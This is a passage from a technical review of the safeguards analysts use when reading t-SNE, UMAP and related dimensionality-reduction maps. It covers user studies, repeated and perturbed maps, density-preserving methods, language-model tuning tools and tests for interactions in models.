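| Data (number of variables) | Correlation, t-SNE | Correlation, UMAP |
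|---|---|---|
| Wine (13) | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Dry beans (16) | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Skin diseases (34) | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Musk molecules (166) | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Spoken letters (617) | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Handwritten digits (784) | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The agreement is weaker for the three data sets with the most variables, which are closest in size to neural network activations. High correlations are also less informative than they look, because both measures describe how far the map stretches a point's true neighbourhood and neither detects false neighbours. If a map drew two distant clusters exactly on top of each other without distorting either, $\lambda_1$ would be 1 everywhere, although many of each dot's neighbours would be false.

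Meneses and colleagues interpret $\lambda_1$ values above 1 as stretching and values below 1 as shrinking. But whether a value exceeds 1 depends on the data's units, since multiplying all the data by 10 leaves a t-SNE map unchanged but divides $\lambda_1$ by 10. Comparing values between regions of the same map is safer.

### Whether the displays help people

*Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (Heulot, Fekete and Aupetit, 2017) tested a display called ProxiViz. When the user selects a point by pointing at it, ProxiViz colours the map by each point's true distance from the selected one, from white for near to black for far. Twenty-four people from two data-analysis laboratories answered questions about maps of eight data sets, first with the bare map and then with ProxiViz. Each person completed 64 trials. Half of the questions were hard, usually because the map was misleading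 in the area they asked about.

| Question | Gain in accuracy with ProxiViz | Gain on hard questions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this dot an outlier, or mislabelled? | 16 points | 30 to 38 points | about 2 times as long |
| Do these two groups belong to the same cluster? | 35 points | 74 points | about 2 times as long |
| How many clusters are there? | not significant | not significant | about 3 times as long |

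People using the bare map got nearly all the hard questions about two groups wrong, although guessing would have been right half the time. Yet they were no less confident in their individual answers than when using ProxiViz.

The gains probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use, because the researchers chose places where the map was wrong. Everyone also saw the bare maps first, so practice may have improved their results with ProxiViz. To count clusters, users had to remember the colours from many positions of the pointer, and some felt lost. When clusters were well separated, people counted them slightly better on the bare map.

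Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues (2022) tested such displays in two later experiments, reported in *Distortion-aware Brushing for Reliable Cluster Analysis in Multidimensional Projections*. In each, 12 participants tried to select all images of a particular digit on a map. In some trials, darker dots marked dense regions of the data. In others, the display also darkened the points truly close to those under the cursor, much as ProxiViz does. Neither version had a significant effect on accuracy or time.

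However, the maps showed each point as a small picture of its digit, so participants could recognise false neighbours without the display. An experiment with 12 people can also miss a modest effect. The result therefore does not contradict Heulot and colleagues' findings for plain dots.

Moving the points helped more. Jeon and colleagues' tool pulls true neighbours towards the selected points and pushes false ones away. It was more accurate than three existing selection tools on badly distorted maps, while all four did well on maps with little distortion. Participants took longer with it, but 20 of the 24 felt most confident using it. The researchers warn that moving the points can create new errors elsewhere and encourage users to select points that resemble those they already have, so the tool can return all points to their original positions.

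Both research teams used only data with real clusters, so neither tested the displays against false ones.

### Explaining the map instead of the model

The main objection to tools that name variables is that they explain the projection rather than the model. On the PCA map from the earlier example, where the model's output is $x_1x_2$, DimReader would draw vertical lines for $x_3$ and horizontal ones for $x_4$, and would show that changing $x_1$ or $x_2$ moves no dots. This describes the map correctly, but the model's output depends only on $x_1$ and $x_2$.

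The same problem can arise with a network's activations. Meneses and colleagues trained an image classifier on 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs and mapped its activations with t-SNE. Some small clusters contained both animals, and FADEx attributed them to wire fences and grids in the pictures. This is useful to know about the activations, but the classifier may still not use fences to tell cats from dogs. Meneses and colleagues say that the image regions FADEx highlights appear to match those the classifier uses, but that this needs further study. One could test it by removing the fence from a photograph and checking whether the classifier's prediction changes.

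An explanation can also make a false cluster more convincing. At perplexity 2, t-SNE draws the 500 points of Gaussian noise with 100 variables as clumps, and an analyst might select a clump of 20 points. Even for 20 points chosen at random, the average of the most distinctive variable would differ from its average in the other points by about 0.6 standard deviations. The difference would probably be larger for a clump, because its points are close neighbours. Rainer and colleagues' method would list such variables as the reasons for the clump, and DimVis could also search thousands of pairs of variables for a combination that happens to separate the 20 points from the rest. The description of the 20 points would be accurate, but the analyst might then name the clump after the top variable and look for the cause of a group that doesn't exist.

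ProxiViz would do better here. In this noise, about 95% of a point's distances to the others lie between roughly 12 and 16. Pointing at a dot would therefore shade nearly all the others similarly dark, with no clear change at the edge of the clump. Colouring by false and missing neighbours would help only with a suitable $k$. The clumps consist largely of true nearest neighbours, so at $k=2$ many dots would look correct. At $k=50$, at least 31 of a dot's nearest neighbours in the data would lie outside its clump of 20, and the display would mark errors across most of the map.

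## Safeguards that repeat, replace or check the map

Variable labels and error colours leave the map unchanged. An analyst who doubts a map can also redraw it under slightly different conditions, switch to another method, or test their interpretation without using a map.

### Drawing the map many times

t-SNE and UMAP make random choices, so two runs on the same data can give different maps. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, measured the differences for UMAP at its default settings on 31 data sets. They made 1,000 maps of each data set with fewer than 100,000 points, and 100 or 10 maps of the larger ones. They then compared each map with the first by Procrustes distance, which is the mismatch that remains after one map has been shifted, turned and resized to fit the other as closely as possible.

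The distances varied greatly between data sets. On one, circles-3D, the number of visible clusters and outliers changed from run to run. The researchers propose aligning all the maps and placing each point at the median of its positions. Median maps did about as well as single runs on most quality measures, and the median map of circles-3D showed the clusters in the data. The researchers also drew ellipses around the points to show how far each one moves between runs, but they have not yet tested whether such displays help readers.

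Two maps can have a large Procrustes distance even when their clusters are stable. If ten clusters keep all their members but swap positions, no rotation can align the maps.

A small distance between repeated maps does not mean that the map is right either. UMAP's maps of a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud hardly changed over 1,000 runs, yet they all showed dense and sparse patches that the underlying distribution lacks. Repeating a run changes the random choices in the optimisation but not the neighbour graph, so points that happen to lie close together in the sample attract one another every time.

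Changing the data slightly before each run can expose false structure in a map. When Nylund and colleagues added 1% or 5% noise, the median map showed less false structure, and the quality scores barely changed. When they added more noise or made maps from random subsets of the data, the scores for local structure fell, while several scores for clusters and global structure improved.

Some shapes in a map come from the method itself, and repeating the analysis on completely new data cannot reveal this because the same shape appears again. PCA, for example, draws a parabola for nearly every random walk.

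### Changing the data in controlled ways

Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026), in *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, change the data in three ways:

- They draw a new sample from the existing points, allowing repeats. In a sample as large as the original, about 37% of the points are missing and others appear more than once.
- They add random noise of up to about 2% of the data's range.
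- They copy unusual points, adding up to 10% to the size of the data set.

They repeat each change ten times at several strengths. They use trustworthiness, continuity and other measures to score each map against the altered data it came from, rather than comparing the maps with one another.

PCA was sensitive to copied outliers. Its map of 6,188 cells from the worm *C. elegans* showed several paths along which neurons develop, but only one remained clearly visible after the researchers added copies amounting to 1% of the data. PCA gives long distances the most weight, so a few extra copies of remote points can turn its axes towards them. The copies improved the multidimensional scaling (MDS) map of the same data, making visible some paths that had been hard to see. Hasan and colleagues turned this into a method that deliberately copies outliers, but they have not checked whether copying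 random points would work as well.

t-SNE usually scored higher than UMAP but was not always stable. Noise of 2% blurred the paths in the worm data, and copying 2% of the points rearranged a mixed cluster of blood cells.

Stability and accuracy can also conflict. A robust version of PCA hardly changed when outliers were copied, but it scored lower than ordinary PCA on trustworthiness and continuity. Partly for this reason, Hasan and colleagues set no general limit for acceptable change. They treat a pattern's survival as additional support for it, not as proof.

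### Methods that preserve density or global structure

If the usual methods distort what the analyst wants to read, another method may preserve it better. densMAP adds density to UMAP's objective. It gives each point a local radius, the square root of the weighted average squared distance to its neighbours, and rewards agreement between the radii $r_i$ in the data and $R_i$ on the map:

$$\text{densMAP loss}=\text{UMAP loss}-\lambda\,\mathrm{corr}(\log r_i,\;\log R_i).$$

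This reward can conflict with UMAP's attraction between neighbours. Poorna and Cicerone (2026) found in *ScaleMAP* that densMAP scatters some points far from their neighbours, where the attraction is too weak to bring them back. Their own method divides the map distance between two points by $\sqrt{r_ir_j}$ before calculating the forces, so sparse regions spread out without a separate reward. The table gives their results for images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). A point is stranded if none of its 100 nearest neighbours in the data are among its 100 nearest on the map.

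| | UMAP | densMAP | ScaleMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of local radii ($R^2$) | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Share of the 15 nearest neighbours kept | 13.3% | 7.0% | 14.3% |
| Stranded points | 0.11% | 3.48% | 0.19% |

In their review of misuse, Jeon and colleagues are more positive about densMAP and call its preservation of local structure competitive. Poorna and Cicerone are promoting a rival method, but the loss they report, almost half the preserved neighbours, is a good reason to check densMAP's neighbourhoods before relying on them.

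Even a perfect densMAP correlation would not guarantee correct relative sizes. The correlation is 1 whenever $\log R_i=a+b\log r_i$ with $b>0$. If $b$ is 0.3, a cluster whose original radii are ten times another's appears only about twice as wide. *DMT-Dens* (2026) explains that the usual score has the same weakness, because it compares only the order of the radii. At best, a reader can therefore trust such a map to show which cluster is denser, but not by how much.

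PaCMAP, introduced in *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020), aims to preserve global structure with the help of "mid-near" pairs. For each point, the program picks six others at random and pairs the point with the second nearest of them. On average, about 29% of the data lie closer to the point than this partner does. *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (2024), which applies PaCMAP to trained agents, gives the objective as

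$$w_{N}\!\!\sum_{\text{neighbours}}\!\frac{\tilde d_{ij}}{10+\tilde d_{ij}}+w_{M}\!\!\sum_{\text{mid-near}}\!\frac{\tilde d_{ij}}{10000+\tilde d_{ij}}+w_{F}\!\!\sum_{\text{far}}\!\frac{1}{1+\tilde d_{ij}},$$

where $\tilde d_{ij}$ is the squared map distance plus 1. The first two sums pull pairs together and the third pushes them apart. The weight $w_M$ starts high and falls to zero, so the program settles the broad arrangement first and then refines the details. The objective depends on which pairs belong to each group, but not on how far apart they are in the data, so it has no term for density. Nor does PaCMAP always preserve global structure best, as Han's audit showed.

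UMATO (Jeon, Ko and colleagues, 2025) also works from the large scale to the small. It first selects hub points that appear in many other points' neighbour lists. It lays out the hubs using all the distances between them, then uses UMAP's procedure to add the points linked to them. On 20 real data sets, it preserved global structure better than the widely used methods in the comparison, with a slight loss of local structure. It positions any points not linked to the hubs in a separate final step, so readers should be careful about apparent outliers.

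Most of the evidence for these methods comes from their own developers, and the mathematical limits on flat maps apply to all of them.

### Testing a map on new data

Researchers usually test a predictive model on data that it has not seen. They can do the same with PCA by reconstructing new points from their map positions and measuring the error, but an ordinary t-SNE map cannot place new points or turn positions back into data. Chang, Zikry and Allen (2026), in *MEDAL*, add both abilities to a finished map by training a neural network to imitate it. An encoder $e$ turns each data point $x_i$ into a map position, and a decoder $d$ turns the position back into data. Training solves

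$$\min_{e,d}\;\frac1n\sum_i\lVert x_i-d(e(x_i))\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_i\lVert e(x_i)-z_i\rVert^2\le\varepsilon,$$

where $z_i$ is the point's position on the original map and $\varepsilon$ is very small. If the network did not match the map closely, its errors would describe a different map, so Chang and colleagues discard any run that fails this condition.

The researchers used the error on new points to choose settings. For UMAP maps of handwritten digits, the error was lowest at $k=35$. A map with $k=6$ had sharper clusters but placed some new digits far from the rest of their class. For about 25,000 cells of the freshwater animal Hydra, the best t-SNE perplexity was 499, far above the usual range of 5 to 50. The errors of individual points were also informative. Badly written digits had high errors. When the researchers fitted a map to retina cells from one macaque,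 cells from another macaque had higher errors than new cells from the first.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that MEDAL inherits the faults of the map it imitates. A low reconstruction error is especially weak evidence that the map shows gaps and densities accurately, because a flexible decoder can learn to undo a distortion. If a map moves two clusters farther apart or enlarges one of them, the decoder may reconstruct their points equally well.

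The error also gives most weight to variables with high variance. In the earlier example where the model's output is $x_1x_2$, a map of $x_3$ and $x_4$ leaves an average squared error of $1+1=2$, while a map of $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves $9+4=13$. An analyst who chose the map with the lower error would choose the map of $x_3$ and $x_4$, which omits both variables the model uses.

### Letting software choose the map

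Jeon and colleagues recommend partial automation, which would handle routine settings, warn about unsuitable ones and adapt its help to what the user already knows. It could include a language model with access to reliable information about the methods.

Jeon and colleagues object to full automation because users who never choose a perplexity may not learn what it does, and may then fail to recognise a bad map. Presenting one map as the best could also discourage users from comparing several, which the researchers consider the real purpose of the exercise. They say nobody yet knows how much to automate, or how to measure a user's knowledge reliably.

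Susam and Mu's system, AutoTuneVis, is closer to full automation. Its language model receives the plot, its quality scores and two tree diagrams that show how the cell types group in the data and on the map. The model writes a diagnosis and recommends new settings in each round, for up to ten rounds. In one example with kidney cells, it raised t-SNE's perplexity from 30 to 80 and changed three other settings, and its own rating of the map rose from 6.8 to 8.9 out of 10.

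That rating is weak evidence of improvement because the same model recommended the changes. Susam and Mu therefore asked four specialists to assess 2,833 statements by three language models, all since superseded. The specialists judged 88.5% fully correct and 2.5% wrong. Most of the wrong statements were about differences between the two trees, which is worrying because comparing the trees is meant to show where the map misrepresents the data.

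The specialists also ranked plots from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) without knowing how they were made. AutoTuneVis improved t-SNE's average rank from 2.38 at the default settings to 1.46, but worsened UMAP's from 1.54 to 1.88 and PaCMAP's from 1.46 to 1.62. On a combined quality score, AutoTuneVis and a random search each won three of six comparisons, though the specialists preferred AutoTuneVis's plots. Because the specialists judged the plots by eye, on criteria such as cluster separation, they may have rewarded exaggerated clusters.

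The system gives a reason for every change, which partly addresses the concern about lost understanding. But the models changed three to six settings per round on average, so a user cannot tell from the result which reason was right.

### Checking a reading in the full data

An analyst can check most readings of a map against the original data by looking up a point's nearest neighbours, comparing the average distances within and between two clusters, or comparing the local radii of points in each. If the groups were labelled independently of the map, a classifier trained on all the variables and tested on new points can show whether they differ, even if the map does not separate them, as in Lee's study of paradoxes.

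Poorna and Cicerone's map showed a narrow bridge between two types of immune cell, monocytes and neutrophils, that was missing from UMAP's map. To check the bridge, they linked each cell in it to its two nearest neighbours in the data, and the links supported the connection. These data were lists of 50 numbers that another program had computed from the gene measurements, so the check could not reveal errors from that earlier step.

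Clusters that the analyst found on the map need more care, because an ordinary significance test is circular. Suppose we draw 500 values from a single Gaussian distribution with variance 1 and call the upper half one cluster and the lower half another. The two averages differ by about 1.6, and a t-test gives a statistic of about 30, where 2 usually counts as significant. This difference exists only because we divided the values by size. Testing on held-out values does not help, because dividing them at the same point produces about the same difference.

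A null model avoids this problem if the analyst repeats the search for clusters on data drawn from it. In this example, splitting samples from a single Gaussian distribution in half would show that values around 30 are typical. Clustering algorithms need the same comparison because many divide even pure noise into groups.

Programs such as EMBEDR and scDEED apply null models or resampling to individual points to show which parts of a map are reliable. Chang and colleagues compared both with MEDAL on the Hydra cells and found that they took 110 and 351 minutes, against 43 for MEDAL. The rival programs they tested also often favoured the most extreme settings available. Independent comparisons would be more convincing, because Chang and colleagues developed MEDAL.

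### Testing the model itself

The direct test of whether a model relies on an interaction is to change two variables separately and together, since no analysis of the inputs alone can show this. As in the example of the two drugs, $\Delta$ is the output with both changed, minus the output with only the first changed, minus the output with only the second changed, plus the output with neither changed. The models $x_1x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ had the same Shapley values at the input (1, 1), but when the test changes the signs of the variables, $\Delta$ is $1+1+1+1=4$ for the product and $-1-0-0+1=0$ for the sum. Testing all 4,950 pairs of 100 variables takes 5,051 runs of the model per input, because the pairs share the unchanged input and the 100 single changes.

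The result can mislead in several ways:

- Averaging $\Delta$ over many inputs can hide an interaction. If the output is $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, $\Delta$ for the first two variables is 4 for half of the inputs and −4 for the other half. The average of its absolute value is safer.
- The scale of the output matters. Suppose a model's log-odds start at −4 and each variable adds 2. $\Delta$ is 0 for the log-odds but 0.28 for the corresponding probabilities.
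- Some combinations are impossible. If a model receives a person's height in both centimetres and inches, changing only one of them shows how the model treats people who cannot exist.

For maps of activations, the equivalent test is to shift an activation along the direction in question and see whether the output changes as predicted. The evidence is strongest if only the predicted answers change, as with parity in Lampinen and colleagues' networks. Shifts of the same length along random directions serve as a control, because even these can change a model's predictions. The result may apply only to the layer tested, as it did for one of the planes fitted to the circle of weekdays.

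The table lists the main threat to each reading and a check that would support it.

| Reading | What can go wrong | Check | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours: adjacent dots are similar | False and missing neighbours | Look up the nearest neighbours in the full data | Well: several audits of real data, and an experiment in which 24 people saw the true distances |
| Cluster: the group exists in the data | Clumps in noise, or merged groups | Cluster the full data and repeat the whole procedure on a null model | Partly: null models have exposed false shapes, but there is less evidence on clusters |
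| Gap: a wider gap means a bigger difference | t-SNE and UMAP exaggerate or rearrange gaps | Compare distances within and between clusters in the full data | Partly: mainly on cell data, where it overturned a comparison of two programs |
| Density: a tighter cluster varies less | t-SNE and UMAP even out densities | Compare local radii in the full data | Partly: common as a score for new methods, mostly in tests by their developers |
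| Outlier: a remote dot is unusual, and other dots are not | t-SNE pulls outliers in, and UMAP can hide them inside clusters | Measure each point's distance to its nearest neighbours in the full data | Little: a proof and experiments establish the problem, but few test the check |
| Axis: position measures a concept | t-SNE and UMAP axes have no meaning, and a PCA axis may reflect units or vector length | Compare positions with simple quantities such as length, then shift activations along the direction | Partly: case studies of a few language models and small networks |
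| Interaction: the model uses two variables jointly | The map may omit the variables, and maps of inputs ignore the model | Change both variables separately and together, and calculate $\Delta$ | Exact for the inputs and changes tried, but little tested as a check on maps |
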